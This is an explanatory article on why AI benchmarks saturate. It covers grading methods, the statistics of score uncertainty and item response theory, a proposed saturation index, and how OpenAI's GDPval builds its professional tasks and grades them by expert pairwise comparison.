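# Why AI benchmarks saturate when tasks take experts an hour to grade: the case of GDPval

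## How a benchmark tells models apart, and why easy tasks stop helping

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Each model attempts every task, a grader marks the attempts, and the model's score is its average mark, usually the percentage of tasks it got right. Companies use these scores to choose models, and governments use them to inform policy. Both uses depend on the benchmark's discriminative power, its ability to show reliably that one model is better than another. Benchmarks tend to lose that power as models improve. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "saturation" for this loss when it happens among the best models and near the benchmark's maximum score.

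Many exam-style benchmarks have saturated, so evaluators have begun testing models on professional work. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025 with tasks from 44 occupations. Such work has no answer key, and an expert may need an hour or more to judge one piece. But the same arithmetic applies to GDPval and a multiple-choice quiz, and it is easier to see in the quiz.

### Ways to grade a task

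How a grader can mark a task depends on how much of the right answer its author can write down in advance.

If a question has exactly one right answer, a computer can grade responses against an answer key. Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade this way, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, drawing on their work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Short written answers are a little harder, because "0.5" and "one half" should both count. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) uses a second AI model to check only whether the response means the same thing as the reference answer. Even fairly small grading models agreed with people about as often as two people agreed with each other.

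Other tasks have countless right answers that share some property a program can check. The main example is computer code, which a test program runs to check the output. *Answer Matching* mentions the smaller example of asking for a graph (a network of points and lines) with a certain property, such as containing a loop. A few lines of code can confirm any correct graph, even though no answer key could list them all. Test programs make mistakes too. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, had to adjust its set-up for one coding benchmark so that slow but correct code would not count as a failure.

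A legal memo or a market analysis has no such property, since two good memos may hardly share a sentence. But an expert can often list what any good memo must contain. That list, with each criterion marked as met or not met, is a rubric. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models learn from material supplied with the task, phrases every criterion as a yes-or-no question and passes a solution only if all the answers are yes. GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI, applies the same rule to questions about 4,592 pages of professional documents, with 1,275 criteria that experts wrote. The best model that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 passed 33.2% of the tasks. However, experts may not foresee everything a rubric needs to cover. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of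 government AI institutes, notes that evaluators may need to revise a rubric once they have seen what models produce.

Some qualities are hard to list, such as whether a slide deck persuades or whether a report puts the important finding first. A grader can still compare two pieces of work and say which is better, or that they tie. This is called a pairwise comparison, and having something to compare against seems to make judges more reliable. *MENLO* (2025), a study of AI judges rating responses in 47 languages, found that a detailed rubric improved one measure of the judges' accuracy by 4.3% when they saw one response at a time, but by only about 1% when they saw two. The second response already gave them much of the help that the rubric did. But a pairwise comparison doesn't give an absolute score, so a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against a weak opponent may win 30% against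 a strong one.

GDPval's experts compare a model's work with a human professional's. Some newer tests mix methods. For example, AA-Briefcase, which Artificial Analysis built around multi-week office projects, uses both a rubric for what a grader can verify and pairwise comparison.

### What a score estimates, and how well

All of these methods can score each task as one for a right answer, a passed test, a fully met rubric or a won comparison, and as zero for anything else. The model's score *p* is then the share of ones among *n* tasks.

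Usually nobody cares about those *n* tasks for their own sake. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a February 2026 publication from the US standards agency, separates "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of questions like them. People who quote a score mostly want the second. To get at it, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score for the very same model. The typical size of that chance error is the standard error:

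SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and model A gets 80 right while model B gets 86. A's standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 points, so its 95% interval runs from 72% to 88%. B's standard error is 3.5 points. The standard error of the 6-point gap is √(4² + 3.5²), or about 5.3 points, so the gap's 95% interval runs from roughly −4 to +16 points. Because that interval includes zero, B's lead could easily be luck.

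Miller recommends comparing the two models question by question, which can make the estimate of the gap more precise without adding questions. This works because both models answered the same 100 questions, and models tend to get the same ones wrong. If the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the gap falls to about 3.8 points, but the confidence interval for the gap still includes zero. Halving that standard error would take four times as many questions.

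The formula also produces intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations for which they knew the true answer. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. In the extreme case, a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly and the formula gives a standard error of zero, which would mean that the model's true accuracy is certain to be 100%. The Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead, gives a range of 84% to 100%.

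### Why information runs out at both ends

Models become harder to tell apart as a test gets easier, because the gaps between their scores shrink faster than the standard error. An easy test can still look precise, because the standard error on a 100-question test falls from 4 points at a score of 80% to 1.4 points at 98%.

Item response theory, a body of methods from educational testing, makes this exact. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. In the simplest version, the Rasch form that *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sets out, the chance of success depends only on the difference between them:

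*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

This is the logistic curve. It passes through 50% where ability equals difficulty, climbs steeply there, and flattens toward 0% on one side and 100% on the other. Imagine a test whose questions are all equally hard, and pairs of models that always differ by exactly one unit of ability:

| Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gap | Questions needed to see the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
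| 0 and 1 | 50% and 73% | 23 points | about 32 |
| 2 and 3 | 88% and 95% | 7 points | about 112 |
| 4 and 5 | 98.2% and 99.3% | 1.1 points | about 730 |

The last column shows the number of questions needed for the expected gap to equal 1.96 times its standard error, treating the two scores as independent. This is a minimum, because even with that many questions, chance would push the measured gap below that threshold about half the time. The improvement in ability is the same in every row, so the rows differ only in how well the test detects it.

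At a score of *p*, the slope of the logistic curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small gain in ability raises the score by about *p*(1 − *p*) times that gain. The variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is also *p*(1 − *p*). Statisticians measure the information in one answer as the slope squared divided by the variance, which is again *p*(1 − *p*). It peaks at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and falls to about 0.105 at 88% and below 0.018 at 98.2%. About fourteen questions that a model gets right 98.2% of the time therefore provide as much information as one that it gets right half the time.

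*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller version in which questions also differ in discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Information is then *a*²*p*(1 − *p*). The paper applies this version to HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and simulates a model improving steadily during training. The most informative questions were very easy at the start and very difficult at the end, so no fixed set of questions was best throughout.

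The value of *p*(1 − *p*) stays the same if success and failure are swapped, so a very hard test separates models as poorly as a very easy one. Two models that score 0.7% and 1.8% are one unit of ability apart, just like the pair at 98.2% and 99.3%, and separating them takes the same 730 questions. The guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science counts tests that are too easy or too hard as useless for comparing models. As models improve, though, a test that is too hard becomes more informative, while one that is too easy becomes less so.

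Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. If only 50 of 1,000 questions still trip up any leading model, the test is about as useful for comparing those models as a 50-question test. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examined the results of 72 models released after June 2024 on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, and found that many of the questions no longer challenged them. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) counted questions whose information had fallen almost to zero and found the most for the weakest and strongest models. Some of that collapse came from treating each question's difficulty as exactly known, and it largely went away once the calculation allowed for uncertainty about difficulty, so such counts can overstate the loss.

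Better scoring can recover some of the information lost in a plain percentage. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes two models that both scored 83.3% but had clearly different estimated abilities because they got different questions right. A correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of ability than a correct answer to an easy one. A stricter standard for passing can also help separate models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 prompts that people find simple. The top five scored between 96% and 98% on single attempts, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be right every time across repeated attempts and close variants of a prompt. Requiring repeated success makes each task harder, which moves scores back toward the steep part of the curve.

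### The exams that models outgrew

MMLU, a multiple-choice test published in 2021 covering dozens of school and university subjects, was for some years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. Harder exams followed: GPQA in 2023, with graduate-level science questions meant to be hard to answer even with a web search, and MMLU-Pro in 2024. By January 2025 models had passed 90% on MMLU, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) gave this as the reason for building another test. Subject experts wrote its 2,500 questions, each with a single known answer, and its creators meant it to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The leading models at the time did badly on it.

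Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, collected the published results of four leading models in August 2026. None of the developers still reported a score on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test. The best scores were 91.6% on MMLU-Pro, 94.1% on GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) and 64.7% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools allowed. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 94.1% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a model scoring three points lower could be just as good.

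Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index of model ability on September 4, 2026, calling it saturated. On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined version of 1,000 questions, 21 months after the original came out. *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GPQA Diamond and the original exam as "legacy" tests, along with MMLU-Pro and MATH-500.

Some evaluators have kept writing harder exams, but a high exam score has turned out to be a poor guide to whether a model can do a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's own benchmark index, met the standard the group sets for its employees. Long professional tasks come closer to measuring what users want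 to know. They also give a model many more chances to make mistakes, so scores should take longer to reach the flat top of the curve.

Benchmarks that rely on expert work tend to have fewer tasks. Bowyer and colleagues give CUAD and FrontierMath as examples. CUAD has 510 contracts, which law students labeled and experienced attorneys reviewed at an estimated cost of around $2 million. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, produced by more than 60 mathematicians. Even at the ideal difficulty, where models score about 50%, a score on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.9 points. Two models would have to differ by about 8 points before a simple comparison of their scores could rule out chance.

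## How saturation is defined and measured, and what goes with it

Researchers define "saturated" in different ways. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), an analysis of 39 models on 14 benchmarks, calls a benchmark saturated once leading models score above 90%. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) uses the term when the best models match human performance within the margin of error. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026), a comparison of robot-control benchmarks, uses it when the best system is expected to succeed at least half the time on 90% of the tasks. By the arithmetic of the previous section, a task that a system completes half the time is about as informative as a task can be, so a benchmark can meet this last definition and still separate systems well.

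Akhtar and colleagues base their definition of saturation on whether a benchmark can still tell the best models apart, which none of these rules checks directly.

### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Under their definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are so close that chance could explain the gaps and the best score is near the ceiling, the highest score the benchmark can record in practice. If the top models are tied but score well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated instead.

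The difference matters because stagnation can end. A new kind of model may pull ahead and spread the scores out again, as happened on the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles that Akhtar and colleagues give as their example. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) found many such cases among older benchmarks for language and computer vision. Of the 1,079 curves of record scores it classified, about 460 resembled steady growth, 378 leveled off early, and 241 stayed flat for a while and then jumped. A curve can also be flat because researchers lost interest in the benchmark.

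Akhtar and colleagues don't use human performance to define saturation, because human baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured, and because a benchmark can still distinguish between models that outperform people. For example, if one model beats human experts in 60% of comparisons and another in 80%, both are above human level, but with enough tasks we can easily tell which is better.

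The ceiling is harder to estimate. Ott and colleagues point out that even a perfect model might never score 100%, because the answer key is wrong for some questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tried to estimate ceilings by fitting growth curves to results up to December 2025. The curves leveled off at 94% for MMLU, 92% for GPQA Diamond and 104% for HumanEval, a coding test whose maximum score is 100%.

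Akhtar and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the highest score any model has reached as the ceiling. But the best model is then at the ceiling by definition, so they can measure only how close the top scores are to each other.

### The saturation index, step by step

The index expresses that closeness as a number between 0 and 1. MATH-500, the mathematics test that leading developers have stopped reporting, is a good example because its top scores are so high.

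The calculation starts with the five best scores on a leaderboard, *s*₁ to *s*₅. On MATH-500 these ran from 99.2% down to 98.2%, a gap of one point. Next comes an "effective" test size, which is the square root of the real one:

*n*_eff = *n*^0.5

MATH-500 has 500 questions, so its effective size is about 22. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models is then

SE = √( [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)] / *n*_eff )

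This is the usual formula for two independent scores, except that *n*_eff replaces *n*. For MATH-500 it gives 3.4 points. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives the normalized range, *R*:

*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

Here *R* is 1 / 3.4, or about 0.30. The last step converts *R* into the index:

*S* = e^(−*R*²)

If the first and fifth models tie, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, the index falls toward 0. MATH-500 has an index of 0.92.

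The paper sorts index values into five bins: very low (under 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above). It also proposes a yes-or-no test that counts the top models as statistically alike if *R* is below 1.96. An *R* of 1.96 corresponds to an index of about 0.02, so a benchmark can fall in the "low" bin even though its top models count as alike. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, has an *R* of 1.23 and an index of 0.22, and the paper describes it as still strongly discriminative.

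The formula has no term for how far the scores are from 100%, or from any other independently set ceiling. LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, gets an index of 0.99 although its top score is about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. A benchmark labeled "very high saturation" may therefore be one where models have stopped improving for now but could still score much higher.

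### What shrinking the test does to the results

Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the test size so that size doesn't dominate the index. With the ordinary standard error, a trivial gap would count as real on a large enough test, so very large benchmarks would almost never count as saturated. Leaderboard scores also contain errors that extra questions can't remove, such as those caused by differences in how each developer ran the test.

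The square root also reduces the effect of mistakes in the recorded test size. The paper's data lists 564 questions for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Correcting the number would only move the index from 0.80 to 0.88, and both values are in the "high" bin.

But the authors chose the power of 0.5 and didn't derive it from measurements of how noisy leaderboards are. The formula accepts any power from 0 to 1, and a power of 1 gives the ordinary standard error. The table below shows the index for each of the five benchmarks that the paper works through, recalculated with the full number of questions.

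| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth | Index with √*n* | Index with full *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (borderline high) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 (high) | under 0.001 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 (moderate) | under 0.001 (very low) |
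| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 (low) | under 0.001 (very low) |

None of the five stays in its original bin. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, goes from "high" to "very low". Its first and fifth models are 2.9 standard errors apart by the ordinary formula, above the usual threshold of 1.96. On LiveBench and MATH-500, chance could still explain the gaps.

The five benchmarks rank in the same order in both columns, so the index is more reliable for comparing how tightly two benchmarks' top scores are bunched than for counting how many benchmarks are saturated.

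### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 text benchmarks. They started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. From these, they kept benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, clear scoring rules and enough leaderboard results. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers, and others that filled gaps such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The sample represents well-known text benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to obscure or specialized ones.

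Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the paper's threshold for saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9. The saturated share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. The average index was 0.51 for the youngest group, 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest.

This trend is weak, and the authors note that it isn't statistically significant. If each age group had about 20 benchmarks, the standard error of the 12-point difference would be about 16 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, also treats the result as suggestive rather than as evidence of a law of benchmark aging.

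Two years may also be too long for the youngest group. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* found that robot benchmarks that were hard at release saturated within 7 to 21 months, by its own definition. On RoboDojo, the newest one, the share of tasks that the best system could complete at least half the time rose from 11% to 44% in four months. If text benchmarks saturate at a similar pace, many in the youngest group were already saturated, and comparing them with five-year-old benchmarks would miss most of the change.

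The data also depends on what developers choose to publish. Agarwal and Jain point out that a developer may leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing strategy, so a missing score doesn't prove that the benchmark is saturated. When the strongest models have no published score, the top five on the leaderboard are older models, and the index describes how well the benchmark separated those earlier leaders.

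### What goes with saturation

Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, such as who wrote it and whether its questions were public. Akhtar and colleagues used these records to test six hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | What the 60 benchmarks showed |
|---|---|
| Public tests saturate faster than private ones | No meaningful difference, but only 4 tests were private |
| English-only tests saturate faster than multilingual ones | True of the raw rates, but the multilingual tests were younger (33 months on average, against 49) |
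| Tests written by people last longer than synthetic ones | Expert-written tests had lower saturation at comparable ages, while synthetic tests were too new to judge |
| Closed-ended tests, such as multiple choice, saturate faster than open-ended ones | No meaningful difference between 28 closed and 31 open tests of similar age |
| Older and more widely used tests saturate faster | The index rose with age, but citations and use by developers showed no significant link once the authors accounted for age |
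| Tests with varied wording last longer than those built from templates | No significant difference between 46 untemplated and 14 templated tests |

Age confounds several of these comparisons. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated than expert-written ones, but they were also older. The 40 benchmarks with known faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data, were also both more saturated and older, with an average age of 51.5 months against 30.9 for the other 20. The faults might have helped models reach high scores, or researchers might have had more time to find faults in older benchmarks.

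To separate these influences, the authors fitted a regression, a statistical model that predicts the index from all the properties at once. Age and test size had the most consistent effects. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones were less so. Private test sets, answer format and templates had no reliable effect. The regression accounted for 88% of the variation in the index, but with only 60 benchmarks and so many properties, some of that close fit may come from quirks of the sample.

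The result for test size is partly built into the index. A larger test has a smaller standard error, which raises *R* and lowers the index even if no score changes. With LiveCodeBench's scores, a test of 100 questions would have an index of 0.92, and one of 10,000 would have 0.44. Larger tests do separate models better, for the reasons in the previous section, but because the formula includes test size, the link between size and the index is weak evidence of anything more.

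The finding about private tests is weak for a different reason, which is that it rests on only four private benchmarks. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 15% to 85%. The February 2026 preprint counted eight private benchmarks and also found no meaningful difference. The data are too sparse to rule out either a large benefit or a large harm from keeping questions private.

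There are also two plausible reasons why older benchmarks would be more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues favor exposure, meaning that developers repeatedly tune their models against the same fixed test and some of its questions end up in training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) offers a simpler account. Older tests suited weaker models, and as models improve, first the easy questions and then the harder ones stop separating them. This would happen even if developers never tuned against the test and none of its questions ended up in training data.

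Both accounts predict that saturation rises with age, so data from the 60 benchmarks can't distinguish them, and the paper acknowledges that its analysis doesn't identify the cause. The cause matters for benchmark design because replacing old questions with new ones of the same difficulty would help if the cause is exposure, but not if models have simply become better.

One recent case looks more like improvement. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) chose its questions about Taiwan so that the models available on August 24, 2026 would score between 46.9% and 74.6%. Of the 108 models on its leaderboard, 22 had scored above that range by October 14, and the best scored 91.6%. Seven weeks is a short time for developers to tune models to a new test, although some of the high scorers may just have been missing from the original group. Scores across all the models still spanned 91 points,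 which is useful for comparing strong models with weak ones but doesn't show how well the test separates the few at the top.

### Why open-ended tests may stop below 100%

Scores cluster about as often on open-ended tests as on closed-ended ones, but perhaps at a different level. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the same index to coding, mathematics and question-answering benchmarks from Akhtar and colleagues' data, and added seven writing benchmarks. The mathematics benchmarks with high saturation all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one showed high saturation.

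Majumdar explains this with a "reliability ceiling" for each task:

*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*)

*H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone has seen the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of it the prompt removes. For a sum, the prompt removes all of it, so the ceiling is 1. For a report to a client, some uncertainty remains because the prompt lacks information that the client could supply, such as a preferred format. The rest comes from differences in readers' tastes, and Majumdar argues that no model, however large, can overcome it.

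If that is right, tests of professional writing have a ceiling below 100%, and tightly bunched scores of 70% or 80% could be true saturation. But the same pattern would appear if models had stagnated for a while, or if the judges were too inconsistent to reward real improvements. The index is also less reliable here, because Akhtar and colleagues designed its standard error for accuracy scores on a fixed set of questions. They warn that scores from judges need their own estimates of uncertainty, and GDPval's scores come from judges.

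### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark measures a clearly defined ability well, top models that bunch near the ceiling have probably mastered the task, and Akhtar and colleagues count that as real progress. They see a problem when scores bunch because the test is too small, too shallow or too noisy to show differences that still exist. In their June 2026 slides, they call saturation on a benchmark with known faults the worst case, because people may wrongly conclude that models have the ability in question. They worry especially about regulators, who often can't update an official list of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated.

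Models that tie on a saturated test can still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this with 16 models released in late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers used only tasks that the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved, and only the newer models' correct solutions, so every newer model had a perfect score. An AI judge compared pairs of full transcripts, which show how each model reached its answer. From these comparisons and the known abilities of the earlier models, the researchers predicted each newer model's ability on harder tasks. Their error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every newer model matched the average earlier one.

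Across the half-years from early 2024 to early 2026, the method failed to beat that simple assumption in four of ten cases in mathematics and science. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Still, the transcripts showed differences in ability that the scores didn't show. A company that only needs the solved tasks done can choose the cheaper of the tied models. If it plans to give them harder work, it needs a test that still separates them.

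## How GDPval builds and grades its tasks

A GDPval score depends on which tasks OpenAI chose, who did the human version of each task, and how experts compared that version with the model's. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe these steps in *GDPval*, which they first posted in October 2025 and presented in revised form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

One of the tasks that OpenAI published is to make a stage plot, a diagram that shows a concert venue's crew where a band's musicians and equipment go. The task is in the set for audio and video technicians, one of the 44 occupations GDPval covers.

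### From the US economy to a touring band

OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US gross domestic product in the second quarter of 2024. They ranged from real estate, at 13.8%, to information, which includes film and news, at 5.4%. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the five mostly digital occupations whose workers earned the most in total.

To decide which occupations were mostly digital, the team used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled every task as digital or physical, and the team gave more weight to tasks that were more relevant, important or frequent. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its weighted tasks were digital. Audio and video technicians scored 79%, while counter and rental clerks narrowly qualified at 64%. For the clerks, GPT-4o counted explaining rental fees and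 answering the phone as digital, but not greeting customers or inspecting rental items.

Retail trade supplied only four occupations, so the total is 44 rather than 45. Together, people in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Each occupation has 30 tasks in the full set and five in the public one, so all occupations count equally toward the score. General and operations managers earn $477 billion in total, for example, while concierges earn $1.8 billion. A model that wins half its comparisons has therefore not shown that it can do half of the work by value.

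The tasks also cover only part of each job. Registered nurses qualified with a digital share of 81%, but GDPval tests only work done on a computer and handed over as a file. It leaves out work that requires talking to other people, using a company's own software or handling personal data.

### Who writes the tasks

OpenAI found its experts through LinkedIn and similar sites and by contacting people directly. Applicants needed at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation and a record of promotion and recognition. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. About one in ten qualified. Those who did had 14 years of experience on average, and most lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. Each occupation had at least five experts. OpenAI paid contributors at least $40 an hour.

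These experts wrote the tasks and also produced the reference deliverables, the human work that model outputs are compared with. Because OpenAI selected people with strong careers, matching them should be harder than matching an average worker. How much harder is unclear, since nobody measured how typical workers would do on the same tasks.

Each expert started from work they had done in their own career and turned it into a request that a stranger could carry out. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which documents that company's own way of running the tasks, includes the full stage plot request. It asks for a plot for a five-member band:

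- The two lead singers hear themselves through earpieces. The signal from each of their microphones must therefore split in two, with one copy going to the earpieces and the other to the venue's sound engineer. They also want floor speakers in front of them.
- The drummer sings too, but without earpieces, and needs a floor speaker diagonally in front, at about the 10 o'clock position.
- The guitarist and the bass player each need a floor speaker. The bass player also has a microphone for talking to the audience, plus an accordion and an acoustic guitar that each need a connection box.

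The stage plot must be a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom. The input and output lists must be side by side at the top, and the floor speakers must be numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

A grader can check much of this directly. For example, the band needs five floor speakers and two earpiece feeds, so the output list should have seven entries. But the request lets the technician draw the icons or take them from the internet, so two correct plots could look very different. A busy crew might find one much easier to read, and a grader has to judge that by eye.

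The stage plot request contains all its information in the text, but about two-thirds of the tasks come with reference files. The conference poster for *GDPval* shows one in which a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must write a guide to handling reservations. The concierge must combine a document listing the steps with another containing screenshots to make a branded PDF that works in print and on screen.

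### At least three reviews

Before contributing to GDPval, each expert had to write a practice task that an experienced reviewer approved. An OpenAI model then screened every real submission for problems, such as missing files or a request that would take only five minutes. The experts could ignore its suggestions.

People then reviewed the task in at least three stages:

1. A general reviewer checked that it followed the project's rules.
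2. A reviewer from the same occupation checked that it represented real work, and that a colleague could complete it with the information provided.
3. Another expert sent it back for changes until it met the required standard.

Tasks went through five human reviews on average. OpenAI chose the reviewers mainly from the experts who had written the best tasks, and its researchers checked samples of the approved work.

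This process produced clear requests. Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as well specified, 8% as giving too little information and 3% as giving too much. Clear requests make comparisons fairer because a model is less likely to lose for misunderstanding what the expert wanted. They also remove the need to find out what the client wants, a part of professional work that may be difficult for models.

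### How long the tasks take

The full set contains 1,320 tasks. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, which it calls the gold subset. The experts estimated how long each task would take, and the team multiplied that time by the occupation's median hourly wage to get a dollar value.

| | Full set | Gold subset |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 220 |
| Median completion time | 4 hours | 5 hours |
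| Mean completion time | 8.6 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Longest task | 605 hours | 100 hours |
| Median value | $147 | $175 |
| Mean value | $391 | $398 |
| Most valuable task | $32,029 | $4,114 |

The means are about twice the medians or more because a few tasks are extremely long. The longest takes 605 hours, or about 15 weeks of full-time work. It adds almost half an hour to the mean of all 1,320 tasks, but the median would be the same if it took only 10 hours. Three-quarters of the tasks in the full set take eight hours or less, which is below the mean of 8.6 hours. The dollar values are even more uneven, with the most valuable task accounting for about 6% of the value of the entire set.

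In their analysis of cost savings, Patwardhan and colleagues also give a lower mean for the gold subset, 404 minutes (6.7 hours), which matches the "average of 7 hours" they mention elsewhere. They don't explain the gap between 6.7 and 9.5 hours. They asked several experts to estimate each task's length, so the two means may come from different people's estimates.

Every task counts equally toward the GDPval score, whether it takes an expert 30 minutes or 100 hours, so the median task time is the better guide to what GDPval measures. Half of the public tasks take an expert five hours or less.

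### How the experts grade

Another audio and video technician grades the stage plot. The grader receives the request and two unlabeled plots, one by the human and one by a model. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), graders rank the deliverables and decide whether the AI's version is better than, as good as, or worse than the human's. They also write down their reasons.

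The first round of testing covered seven models: GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model did every public task three times, because the quality of a model's work can vary between attempts. Three experts then graded each attempt, because experts disagree. That gave each model nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total.

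The nine comparisons measure more reliably how well a model makes this stage plot, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle the same technician's next request. By the reasoning behind standard errors, a model's 1,980 comparisons are therefore equivalent to far fewer than 1,980 separate tasks.

GDPval varies the model's attempt and the grader, but each task has only one human deliverable. If the technician who wrote the stage plot task made a careless plot, all nine comparisons would be easier for every model to win. This would raise every model's score, so it would affect the comparison between AI and people more than the ranking of the models.

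The main score is the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judged the model's work at least as good as the human's. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest in the first round, at 47.6%. Because a tie counts as much as a win, a model whose work was exactly as good as the experts' would score above 50%. For example, if graders called 10% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly, it would score 55%. OpenAI's 50% threshold for parity with experts is therefore slightly too low.

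### Why the grading is only partly blind

OpenAI removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content of the work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized which model produced some of it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

A grader who recognizes AI work may judge it more harshly or more favorably. The paper has no data on how often graders correctly identified AI work or whether doing so changed their verdicts, so we don't know which way any bias would go. Bias could also affect some models more than others, since a grader who dislikes AI work would penalize a model with an obvious style more than one that writes like a person.

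The models also ran in different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it through a task. OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code. It ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps, which handled files more reliably than their APIs. This let each model use its best features, but the scores therefore reflect whole products, not just the models.

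### What graders rewarded and punished

The graders' written reasons show why models lost. Patwardhan and colleagues read them and found three main kinds of fault. They then used an AI model to sort all the reasons into these and smaller categories. The table adds up the smaller categories for four of the models, as a share of each model's comparisons.

| Fault | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
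|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not following instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

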